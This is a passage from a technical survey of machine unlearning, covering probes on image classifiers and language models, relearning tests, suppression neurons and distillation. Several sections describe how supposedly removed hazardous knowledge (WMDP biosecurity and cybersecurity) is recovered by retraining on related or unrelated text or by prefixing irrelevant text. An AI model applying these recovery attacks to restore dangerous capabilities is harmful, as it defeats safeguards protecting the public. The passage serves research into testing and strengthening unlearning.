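Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the direction's effect on the next layer, and $\alpha=0$ changes nothing. The value of $\alpha$ increases with depth and with how well a probe can separate the forgotten class from the rest, so early layers, whose features are shared by all classes, change least.

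In the ten-class example above, DAMP would have nothing to remove, because the class means add up to zero and the forgotten class's mean is therefore minus the sum of the others. Activations in real networks usually have a nonzero common average, which leaves a direction for DAMP to remove.

Hatami and colleagues score each method by taking the drop in how well a probe separates forgotten from retained images, then subtracting the loss of probe accuracy on the retained classes. On CIFAR-10, where the classes to forget were cats and dogs, gradient ascent with a retain term, random labels, SalUn and others scored near zero or below, while DAMP came closer to a retrained network. DAMP kept output accuracy on the forgotten class at zero, and with a ResNet-18 it retained 86.2 per cent accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes, about the same as retraining. But when DAMP was used to remove ten Tiny-ImageNet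 classes from a small five-layer network, accuracy on the rest fell to 34.7 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent after retraining.

One adjustment undermines the claim that DAMP removes the class. The formula keeps $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, but in some experiments Hatami and colleagues added a fixed amount to it, including 3 for a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet. An $\alpha$ of 3 multiplies the layer's response to the forgotten direction by −2, making it stronger than before and reversing its sign, much like the flipped vector in Gao and colleagues' proposition.

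Hatami and colleagues also had the five-layer network forget nine CIFAR-10 classes one after another. With random labels, accuracy on the newest forgotten class was always zero, but after the second request accuracy averaged 44.5 per cent across the two forgotten classes, so accuracy on the first must have returned to about 89 per cent. If the later training used no images from the first class, the network had kept nearly everything it needed to recognise that class. With DAMP, the average across forgotten classes never rose above 0.1 per cent.

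Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *One-Point Contraction*, apply the forget loss directly to the network's features. To show how much information about forgotten images other methods leave in the features, they first tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. For each method, they fitted a linear map from the unlearned network's features back to the original network's, without using the forgotten images. Applying this map to the forgotten images' features restored accuracy on those images to within 5 to 15 per cent of the original network's. The map requires the original network, so it is a diagnostic tool rather than a practical attack.

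Their remedy shrinks the features of every forgotten image towards zero while preserving those of the retained classes. Zero features give every class the same logit, apart from the constants in $b$, so the output becomes nearly uniform. Unlike the projection in the last layer, this erases the differences between forgotten images, so training a new last layer cannot recover them.

The forget-set images can still be identified after the contraction. If a network has forgotten a single class, that class's images are the ones with features near zero. A probe trained on all ten classes can recognise them by giving the forgotten class zero weights and a small positive bias, so that its logit is the largest only when the features are close to zero. A probe that only separates "forgotten" from "retained" might miss them completely, because zero can lie in the middle of the retained classes, where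 no single linear boundary can separate it from all of them.

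## What probes find in language models after forgetting

An image class has thousands of examples, so an experimenter can fit a probe on some of them and test it on others. But a founding date has one right answer, and a memorised passage has one continuation. A probe fitted on a single fact could learn the answer from the experimenter's labels, so its success wouldn't show that the model still stores the fact. The experimenter must therefore decide which activations to read, what the probe should predict and which examples to hold back for testing.

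### Where to read and what to predict

A language model computes a list of activations for every token at every layer. The activations at one token help predict the next, so the natural place to look for a fact is the token just before the answer. In "The World Health Organization was founded in 1948", that token is "in". For answers of several tokens, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) read the activations at every token from the one before the answer through the answer's second-to-last token, in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*.

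*LUMOS* (2026) instead follows each question in the input with a correct or incorrect answer, and its probe predicts which it is from the last token. The paper fits a separate classifier for each layer and reports the score from the layer that does best on a set of development questions. Because "correct" means the same thing for every question, the probe can be tested on questions that were not used to fit it.

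A probe needs to be tested on questions it was not fitted to, because activations have so many dimensions. Pythia-70M, a small open language model, has 512 numbers per token at each layer. A linear classifier with 512 inputs can separate almost any 500 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on the examples used to fit it is not evidence that the activations contain the information being probed for.

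*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter split, with sequences generated from an artificial grammar. The probe learns to read a grammatical symbol from sequences that use only the rules the model should keep. The test sequences express the same symbol through a deleted rule. A high score requires the network to represent the symbol the same way under the kept and deleted rules, so a low score may mean only that the representations differ.

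### A probe for memorised passages

Rupa and Andy's *Probe-Geometry Alignment* tests whether activations mark a text as memorised. They chose texts that models see very often in training, such as software licences and the "lorem ipsum" filler text, and wrote a control in a similar style for each. The MIT licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", while its control begins "Permission is explicitly denied". The test has four steps:

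1. Put each of 24 neutral openings before every text and record the activations at the last token.
2. Fit a linear classifier to separate memorised texts from controls, leaving out one text and its control.
3. Test the classifier on the pair left out.
4. Repeat for every pair and average the results.

They then ran the same test on two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. The memorisation gap is the probe's accuracy on the first test minus its accuracy on the second. Averaged over layers, the gap was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, the probe was right 99 per cent of the time on memorised texts and their controls, and 46 per cent of the time on the two sets of paraphrases.

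These tests used only five to eight texts per model. A larger test used 30 documents from Pythia's training corpus, and the gap peaked at 0.41. The model reproduced 98 per cent of the tokens in these documents and 35 per cent of those in the control documents.

Part of the gap does not come from memorisation, since an untrained Pythia-70M had an average gap of 0.19 on seven texts, compared with 0.32 for the trained model. But the untrained model's gap was largest in the first layer and vanished by the last, while the trained model's peaked at 0.64 in the fourth. When the memorised and control texts shared an opening and used similar words, accuracy fell to between 0.59 and 0.73. Vocabulary evidently helps the probe a lot, and the deeper layers give better evidence of memorisation.

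Rupa and Andy also tested whether the model needs what the probe reads. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced the activations $h$ in the fourth layer with

$$h' = h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

The gap in that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the texts, and their log-probability fell by at most 0.12 nats per token. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also reports that, while Pythia-6.9B was learning to match verbs to their subjects during ordinary training, a probe could identify the right verb form before the model preferred it.

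### A perfect score on an edited model

To study forgetting under controlled conditions, Rupa and Andy trained a transformer with about 810,000 weights to recite a sentence containing a secret number. One of its 32 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, was responsible for recalling the number. Editing that head reduced the probability the model assigned to the number from 1 to about 0.0001, but the probe still scored 1.000.

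This perfect score is weak evidence. There was only one secret, so no other memorised text was left to test the probe on after fitting it. The probe also scored 1.000 when the two sentences differed only in the number, and 0.500 after the experimenters zeroed the input vectors for the secret's tokens, so it may just have recognised the digits. The edit also raised the model's perplexity on other text from 1.39 to 337, so the model had lost much more than the secret.

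A version with nine secrets gives better evidence, because the experimenters could hold one out. They used MEMIT, which edits the weights thought to store an association. Recall fell from 0.978 to below 0.0001, but the probe still scored 1.000. A network of the same design that had never learned fixed continuations scored at most 0.66, so the edited model clearly retained something from its training. It is less clear what it retained, because the probe predicts only whether an opening belongs to the memorised group. A model that had lost the secrets but still distinguished the nine openings from others would get the same score.

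The results on Pythia-70M are less conclusive. Gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the memorised texts by 62 nats per token and NPO lowered it by 19, and the probe scored 0.929 after both, the same as on the original model. But when Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and took the best score from five layers, the 95th percentile was also 0.929. With so few texts, a score that high can occur by chance.

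### Training against the probe

Their own method trains the model so that the probe's direction no longer separates memorised texts from controls. It refits the probe every 25 steps on Pythia-70M and adds a penalty for each pair:

$$\big(w\cdot(h_{\text{memorised}}-h_{\text{control}})\big)^2$$

Ordinary training on other text preserves the model's general ability. The method lowered the log-probability of memorised texts by 3.25 nats per token, while perplexity on other text rose from 191 to 216. Training the model to refuse lowered the log-probability by only 1.05 nats per token and raised perplexity to 241.

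A fresh probe on the last layer then had an accuracy of 0.000. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, so an auditor who took this result for complete erasure would be mistaken. If a probe is always wrong, swapping its two answers makes it always right. Rupa and Andy therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, which here is 1.000.

Leaving one text out when fitting the probe may partly explain the reversal. If the penalty makes the seven differences between memorised texts and controls average to zero, any six of them add up to the opposite of the seventh. A probe fitted on those six then points the wrong way on the text left out. Swapping the probe's answers would work for these seven texts, but not necessarily for an eighth.

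The penalty applied only to the last token, and a probe that averaged activations over all tokens still scored between 0.91 and 0.96 in the middle layers. When the experimenters trained against the averaged activations, its score fell to about 0.55, but more flexible classifiers still reached 0.79 in those layers, and probing the last layer still gave 0.93.

### Old library functions in code models

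*Suppression is not Deletion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested forgetting in code models with about seven billion weights. Software libraries regularly replace old functions, and a model trained on old code may keep suggesting them. The study compared four methods: supervised fine-tuning, gradient ascent with a retain term, ReLearn, and changing the weights along a "task vector", which is the difference between a model's weights before and after training on a task. At every checkpoint, linear probes distinguished deprecated from current usage about as well as on the original model.

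The result shows that the four recipes left the distinction between old and new calls in the activations. It is weaker evidence that the models still know which function is out of date, because a probe might separate the calls by spelling, even in a model that had never learned about the change. Probing an untrained network, or one trained only on code from before the change, would help to settle this. A developer may also want to keep the distinction, since a model that recognises old functions can help to update old code.

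### Low probe scores after RMU

The opposite result comes from RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with the WMDP questions. Its loss depends on the activations at a chosen layer instead of the outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\lVert h(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\lVert h(x)-h_o(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ and $h_o$ are the activations of the current and original models, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a constant. Training pushes the activations for hazardous text towards one meaningless vector and keeps those for other text close to their original values.

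Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, fitted linear probes to the layers of Zephyr-7B to predict the correct options for WMDP's biosecurity questions. The original model answered 66.5 per cent of these questions correctly. After RMU, the probes retrieved no meaningful information, as Li and colleagues had found.

RMU's loss trains the model to produce the same vector at a chosen layer for every hazardous question. If this succeeds, a probe on that layer cannot tell the questions apart. But the loss does not depend on later layers, so their weights receive no gradient and keep any knowledge they store, even though those layers no longer receive inputs they can use. A failed probe therefore does not show that the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

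A probe's score can also change with the input. On a model treated with another method, ELM, Jang and colleagues' probes became accurate when irrelevant text preceded the question. The information was still recoverable, but the probes did not find it in the activations for the question alone.

### Probes that write out the answer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that multiple-choice probes miss much of what RMU leaves behind. A method can make such a probe fail just by disturbing the ranking of a few options at one position. Their own probe generates the whole answer. For each layer, they train a new output layer on 80 per cent of the forget questions and test it on the remaining 20 per cent.

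RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on the biosecurity questions, at 31.2 per cent compared with 42.5 per cent for NPO, but the new probes recovered substantially more hazardous content from the RMU model than from the NPO model. The probes also recovered material from models trained with methods that train on outputs. For example, a model trained with NPO answered 2004 when asked about the year of a party in a news article, while a probe on its 28th layer gave the correct year, 2005.

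Reisizadeh and colleagues offer a theorem on how an output can hide such information. Suppose moving the activations along a direction $v$ adds nearly the same number to every logit, so that

$$Wv\approx\lambda\mathbf{1}$$

where $W$ is the output layer and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Such a shift hardly changes the probabilities, so a probe can read information along $v$ that the output does not reveal. This resembles the way an image classifier can hide a class by changing only its last layer. The theorem also assumes random noise that is independent of the prompt, which a network with fixed weights does not produce, so it is best read as an illustration of what is possible.

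The new probe is also linear, since each token's score is a weighted sum of activations, but it differs in the size of its task and the number of weights it can adjust. In the TOFU test it had about 260 million weights and 320 training questions. There were 400 questions about only 20 authors, so the training questions probably covered most of the authors in the test questions. A probe could learn an author's country from a training answer and use it to answer a test question. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no scores for a model that never learned the facts, so it is unclear how much of their probes' performance comes from the activations and how much from the training answers.

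Further training provides separate evidence about RMU. On TOFU, the share of an RMU model's answers that implied the correct one rose from 17.4 to 26.4 per cent after 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, close to the original model's 26.7. Some of this rise may be new learning, because the test questions included those used for retraining. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining on some facts and testing on others that nobody could guess from them, and recovered much of the lost knowledge from RMU models.

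Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a model against their probes. In their results on TOFU, 13.0 per cent of its answers still implied the correct one, although they describe its forgetting as perfect. After retraining, this rose to 20.4 per cent, the same as for NPO, so making the facts harder to detect with these probes did not make them harder to relearn.

### Reading activations with the original model

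Lee and colleagues avoid fitting a probe at all. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the original model, one layer at a time, and let the original model's remaining layers finish the calculation. If the log-probability of the right answer hardly falls, the copied activations still contain what the original model needs. The retrained model supplies the baseline. For each layer $l$, the erasure ratio is

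$$e_l=\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{retrained}}}$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the fall in log-probability, and they limit the ratio to between 0 and 1. In one example, copying the retrained model's activations at layer 13 cost 1.30 nats and copying the unlearned model's cost 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The overall score averages over the layers where the retrained model makes a difference, giving more weight to those where it makes a larger one.

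The same example shows the risk of using a fixed readout. The "logit lens", which applies the model's existing output layer to the activations of earlier layers, gave an erasure score of 0.80, while copying the activations into the original model gave 0.21. Forgetting had apparently moved the information to where the logit lens could no longer detect it, but the original model's later layers could still use it. A linear probe fitted on the original model could fail in the same way, so an experimenter should fit a new one after forgetting.

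Lee and colleagues scored 150 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. The threshold that best separated models trained with the forget set from models trained without it was 0.77. These are the scores for the best version of several methods, chosen by other measures of forgetting and usefulness:

| Method | Erasure score |
|---|---|
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.251 |
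| Gradient difference | 0.515 |
| NPO | 0.619 |
| RMU | 0.667 |
| UNDIAL | 0.871 |

Losses on outputs can therefore change a language model's activations considerably, though most of these versions fall short of the threshold. The result also depends on tuning. NPO's score rose to about 0.82 when the selection took erasure into account and favoured a higher learning rate. Kaleem's probes likewise found little difference between NPO models and a model that had never learned the facts. This conflicts with Rupa and Andy's conclusion that output-based forgetting methods leave the encoding in place, perhaps because their probe tests for a general mark of memorisation rather than a particular answer.

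A high erasure score doesn't prove clean removal, because scrambled activations also lower the log-probability of the right answer when copied into the original model. The score is also capped at 1, so it doesn't measure damage beyond the retrained model's level. RMU's score in particular may reflect scrambling more than lost knowledge.

### Capacity, control tasks and the missing baseline

More flexible probes can find information that linear ones miss, as Samanta and colleagues found in their toy network, so their failure is better evidence that the information is absent. But they can also learn more from their training labels, which makes their success harder to attribute to the model. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label and trains a second probe to predict those labels. If the second probe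 does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's score may come mostly from its capacity to memorise.

Arbitrary labels do not catch every problem, because an untrained network also passes on information about its input. *Learning to Read Out* reports a probe accuracy of 0.928 on an untrained Pythia-6.9B when the task is to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. A probe score of 0.93 after forgetting could therefore be mistaken for strong evidence that knowledge survived.

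The best comparison would be with a model retrained without the forgotten data, as it is for image classifiers, but for large language models such a model is usually available only when the facts are invented, as in TOFU. Probe results on invented facts may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M to memorise a secret, a probe fitted on naturally memorised texts classified the secret no better than chance in nearly every layer.

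Lee and colleagues also tried their method without the retrained model, using only the fall in log-probability. The ranking of the 150 models barely changed (rank correlation 0.994). The fall in log-probability is therefore enough to compare methods or settings on the same forget set, but it does not give developers a threshold for deciding that the knowledge has been removed.

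## Retraining on some forgotten facts to recover others

Probes can miss facts that remain only in the weights, and an ordinary relearning test can't show whether a model has recovered a fact or learned it again. Deeb and Roger's test is meant to avoid both problems by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

### A test that doesn't teach the answers

Suppose a developer makes a model forget the founding year of the World Health Organization, along with the dates of several hundred other events. An attacker then retrains it on most of the other dates, such as 1975 for Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain and 1980 for the release of Pac-Man. Nothing in these dates implies 1948. If the model goes on to answer 1948, and gets most of the other held-out dates right too, the dates must still have been in its weights. The test has four steps:

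1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from each other or from general knowledge.
2. Make the model forget all of them.
3. Retrain it on a random four fifths of them.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth.

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, zero mutual information between the weights and the answer, can't be checked directly, but accuracy on the held-out facts gives a lower bound on that information. If each question has four equally likely answers and the attacker gets a share $a$ of them right, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

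$$I \ge \ln 4 + a\ln a + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{3}$$

for an average fact. The bound is zero at the guessing rate of 0.25. At an accuracy of 0.83 it is 0.74 nats, more than half of the 1.39 nats needed to specify the answer. The facts used for retraining carry no information about the held-out ones, so the attacker must have got this information from the weights.

Low accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because a different attack might have recovered them. Deeb and Roger therefore define the best forgetting method as the one that leaves the lowest accuracy after the strongest attack, though retraining is the only attack they study.

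### Facts learned in pretraining

They built four datasets, each with five parts of 157 questions. Retraining used 628 questions and testing used the other 157.

| Dataset | Facts to forget | Source of the knowledge | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of twentieth-century events | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Exam questions from five groups of subjects | Pretraining | Five other groups |
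| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU subjects |

For MMLU, the held-out questions come from different subjects than the retraining questions. Many WMDP questions overlap or test the same skill, so filtering left only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

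The main model, Llama 3 8B, forgot each dataset by gradient difference, by RMU (which scrambles the activations at a chosen layer) or by training on incorrect answers. The last method applies wrong labels to a language model by turning each wrong option into a sentence, such as one stating that the World Health Organization was founded in 1949. The model then trains on these sentences in the ordinary way. With three wrong options per question, the average target for the year is the same as with random wrong labels. Applying the loss only to the year made no significant difference for this method or for gradient difference.

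The forgetting methods used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a model could not pass just by failing at one format. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by at most 5 per cent of its original value. They then retrained at six learning rates, took the best accuracy and averaged it over two choices of the held-out part. Their main measure is

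$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts considerably, while training on incorrect answers lowered it less. After retraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all three methods on all three sets of pretraining facts. This rate somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing also produces some correct answers. If the original model scored 60 per cent, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 42 per cent, and a rate of 88 per cent would still mean that 79 per cent of the accuracy above chance had returned.

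Stronger forgetting did not prevent recovery. On the Years dataset, accuracy on the forgotten dates recovered well even after RMU had been applied strongly enough to reduce accuracy on the retained data to 25 per cent. Retraining also worked on a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to hinder harmful fine-tuning, once the experimenters had searched widely enough for good training settings.

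Retraining on multiple-choice questions may raise accuracy by teaching a model to guess better. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found signs of this in a similar set of cybersecurity questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the questions where retraining raised accuracy, but in only 14 per cent of the others. Choosing the longest option could explain part of the recovery on WMDP, but not on Years, where every option is a year.

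### Facts learned in fine-tuning

The result was different for the birthdays, which Llama 3 first had to learn by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, but after RMU it stayed high. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its best held-out accuracy was 31.2 per cent, slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, perhaps because it is the best of many runs. The two output-based methods therefore left little that this attack could recover.

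Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, that is another reason to distrust good results on TOFU, because models also learn its invented facts by fine-tuning.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar contrast in models that handle images and text. They used NPO to make two such models forget real faces and landmarks, as well as invented ones taught by fine-tuning. Accuracy on the invented ones dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. Six of the eight earlier benchmarks they list for such models use facts taught by fine-tuning.

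They also offer a theoretical reason. A model can forget fine-tuned facts at no cost by returning to its weights from before the fine-tuning, but no such earlier weights exist for facts from pretraining. If forgetting requires a drop of $\gamma$ in the score on the target, they show that under certain assumptions the score on other knowledge must fall by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

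A bound of this form follows if the target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance the weights move, while the score on other knowledge starts with a slope of at most $\varepsilon_0$ and curves downward at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. The last condition is hard to meet, because a large network's weights can probably move in many directions with little effect on other knowledge.

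Whether a model can return to its earlier weights without losing retained knowledge also depends on the retain set. In the birthday experiment, the retain set was exam knowledge from pretraining, so undoing the fine-tuning would satisfy both the forget and retain losses. In TOFU, the model learns the retained authors in the same fine-tuning as the forgotten ones, so undoing it would remove its knowledge of both.

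This may be why TOFU facts can return. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, using a model that had never learned about these authors as a control. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the correct text rose to at least half the original model's level. Revival ranged from 2.5 to 80 per cent between two groups of gradient difference models, and from 0 to 70 per cent between two groups of RMU models. The groups differed in their erasure score, which Lee and colleagues obtain by copying activations into the original model. For gradient difference, the models with the higher erasure score, meaning more thorough forgetting, were also more useful on other tasks.

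The birthday result is sensitive to small changes in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the forgotten birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered the birthdays. It is unclear why a few names mattered so much, and the contrast with pretraining facts depends on this one dataset.

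### Why independent facts return together

Learning the date of Pac-Man can bring back the forgotten date of the World Health Organization. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) studied this kind of effect before language models, in linear networks that learn a set of associations, partly forget them all and then relearn some. Relearning also improved the other associations if the weights had drifted at random, an effect called free-lunch learning, but made them worse if the weights had decayed towards zero.

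A network with one output shows why. Its output for an input $x$ is $x\cdot w$, and forgetting changes the weights from $w$ to $w+d$. Relearning some associations can move the weights only within the span of their inputs. If $P$ is the projection onto that span, relearning removes $Pd$, so the error on another input changes as follows:

$$x\cdot d\;\longrightarrow\;x\cdot(d-Pd)$$

When $d$ is random with no preferred direction, relearning reduces the average squared error on $x$ whenever $x$ overlaps with the relearned inputs. This holds even if the answers are unrelated, because the same damage $d$ affects all the facts. With decay, $d$ is a negative multiple of $w$, so the part that relearning removes depends on the relearned answers. If those answers average zero and are independent of the other answers, removing that part increases the error on average.

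Questions about different dates are similar, so the inputs they produce inside a language model overlap a great deal. Retraining on some dates could therefore repair damage they share with others, or undo a general tendency to withhold dates. Deeb and Roger worried that the test might fail if a model had instead learned to suppress each fact separately, and built a model to check. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98 per cent accuracy. They then froze those layers and used gradient difference on the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. The second half therefore had to process some people's birthdays differently from others', while the facts stayed in the frozen layers.

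Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the forgotten birthdays and was 82 per cent on the retained ones. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent. This is good evidence that the test can detect hidden facts, since the same kind of facts had mostly failed to return when all the layers could change. But training this model took many attempts, and facts hidden by ordinary unlearning may behave differently.

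### Neurons that suppress the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, give a more specific account of what retraining undoes. They measure each neuron's influence on the probability $P$ of the correct answer by multiplying its activation $h$ by the gradient:

$$A=h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

A positive value means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means the neuron works against it. Suppose two neurons contribute +3 and +1 to an answer. Training can bring the total from 4 to zero by reducing both contributions to zero, or by giving a third neuron a contribution of −4. If later training on other facts weakens the third neuron's contribution to −1, most of the support for the answer returns.

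Yang and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested, including gradient difference and NPO, increased negative influence more than they reduced positive influence. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" and found them mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which tokens are connected.

However, this measure also depends on how confident the model is. For a one-token answer, the gradient of $P$ contains the factor $P(1-P)$, which rises from 0.01 to 0.22 as $P$ falls from 0.99 to 0.33. Every influence, positive or negative, would then grow about 22-fold, even if each neuron affected the log-odds of the answer as before. Yang and colleagues found that positive influences also increased under gradient difference. They interpret this as competition between neurons, but the change in $P(1-P)$ could explain some of the increase.

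Their method, SSIUU, provides a more direct test. It adds a penalty to gradient difference that keeps negative influences from changing. They tested it on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B with three-option questions about real celebrities. They then retrained the unlearned models on 10 or 30 per cent of the forgotten questions, or on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy on the remaining forgotten questions, excluding those the unlearned model still answered correctly, so accuracy started at zero.

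| Method | Llama, 10% of questions | Llama, 30% of questions | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 52.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 |

SSIUU recovers least, which supports the idea that suppression makes forgetting easier to reverse. But random guessing among three options would score 33 per cent, so only higher scores are evidence that facts returned. Scores well below 33 per cent, including SSIUU's, may mean that the model still avoids the correct answer. The forget set held only about 33 questions, so one answer changes these scores by several points.

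The activations of Yang and colleagues' models give clearer support. The team used the logit lens to compare the correct answer with a random wrong one at each layer. After gradient difference, the correct answer scored higher only about 20 per cent of the time in layers 18 to 27, far below the 50 per cent expected from a model that doesn't know the answer. After SSIUU, the figure was about 50 per cent.

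### Retraining on unrelated text

An attacker may not need any of the forgotten facts. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, made two models forget biology using Wikipedia articles, then trained them for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. They used RMU and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss that keeps other outputs close to the original model's. These are accuracies in per cent on biology questions from MMLU:

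| Model and method | Original | After forgetting | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 64.6 | 7.4 | 64.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.6 | 9.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 69.6 | 11.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 69.6 | 13.6 | 69.5 |

In most cases, 100 training steps were enough for a full recovery. Web pages include some biology, but that little training could hardly have retaught the models the subject, so the knowledge must have survived.

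The scores after forgetting are far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because the models often gave no valid answer. When the Llama model trained with LLMU did answer, it was right 57 per cent of the time. LLMU had also badly damaged the models' language ability, raising Zephyr's perplexity on web text from 7.9 to about two billion. Much of the recovery after retraining on web text therefore came from the models being able to give valid answers again.

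Which forgetting method better withstands retraining can depend on whether the retraining data is related to the forgotten facts. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports recovery scores, where lower is better, of 0.32 to 0.36 for RMU and 0.53 to 0.70 for NPO after training on three unrelated tasks. After retraining on related material, NPO did slightly better, scoring 0.69 to RMU's 0.79. Developers can also train a model to resist the effects of unrelated data. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that preparing a model's forgetting to withstand fine-tuning on arithmetic problems also made it more robust to fine-tuning on other tasks. This result is little evidence of what an attacker with some of the forgotten facts could recover.

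### Forgetting that survives retraining

Sondej and Yang argue that forgetting is easy to reverse when it damages knowledge the model also needs for harmless text. A model can become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris by losing that fact or by losing part of what it knows about capitals in general. In their example, the weight change for forgetting the Paris fact also weakened the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by 84 per cent as much. Retraining on an attacker's data can repair this general knowledge, and the specific fact returns with it.

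They tracked 50 forgetting runs on Llama 3.1 8B and recorded when the retain loss first rose by 0.1 per cent. Retraining on other facts reversed only the forgetting that happened after that point. They therefore attribute Deeb and Roger's poor results to allowing a 5 per cent drop in accuracy, although a drop in accuracy is not directly comparable with a rise in loss.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) also reports damage to harmless knowledge related to the target. After RMU removed hazardous knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was about 10,000 times as high on hazardous text and 100 times as high on harmless text from the same fields, but unchanged on general Wikipedia text. A retain set of general text could easily miss the damage to related harmless text.

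Sondej and Yang's remedy, CIR, removes the most common directions from the activations and gradients before using them to calculate each weight change. CIR was allowed to raise loss on Wikipedia text by at most 0.1 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the best competing method, but it lowered accuracy after retraining at least 30 times as much. The ratio is so large partly because the competing methods barely lowered accuracy after retraining. Gradient difference performed poorly because its retain loss could not prevent the damage.

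CIR's main loss acts on the outputs of middle layers. When Sondej and Yang tried losses on the final logits, the best one stopped the model from recalling the harmful answers but not from recognising them among several options. Selective weight changes may therefore not be enough if the loss depends only on the model's final output.

A good result on this test doesn't guarantee that the information has been removed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that retraining could fail to recover facts still in the model if each were hidden in a different part of the network. The test also takes a lot of compute, and it needs facts that don't help to predict each other, which rules out skills such as programming. They also accept that safety may not require removal if a developer can make the information hard enough to reach. That is difficult to show because nobody can try every jailbreak.

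## Copying a model that never learned the material

Most of the methods so far train a model towards outputs that a model without the knowledge would not give, so knowledge might survive in the weights simply because these targets are poor. The best target would be the outputs of the retrained model itself, and Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether matching them is enough. (This is a different group from the Lee and colleagues who copied activations between models.)

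### A perfect target for the outputs

The researchers used networks small enough to train from scratch. A language model with 100 million weights learned from a billion tokens of English web pages and a billion of Korean ones, and had to forget Korean. A second model, with 300 million weights, learned arithmetic mixed with English text, and had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each model, they also trained a retrained version with the same design that was never trained on the material to be forgotten.

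They then trained the original model to copy the retrained model's outputs on both retained and forgotten material, by minimising the KL divergence between the two. This is called distillation and, like SCRUB, it uses a teacher and a student. A second student started from random weights and copied the same teacher on the same data. Both students' divergence from the teacher fell close to zero.

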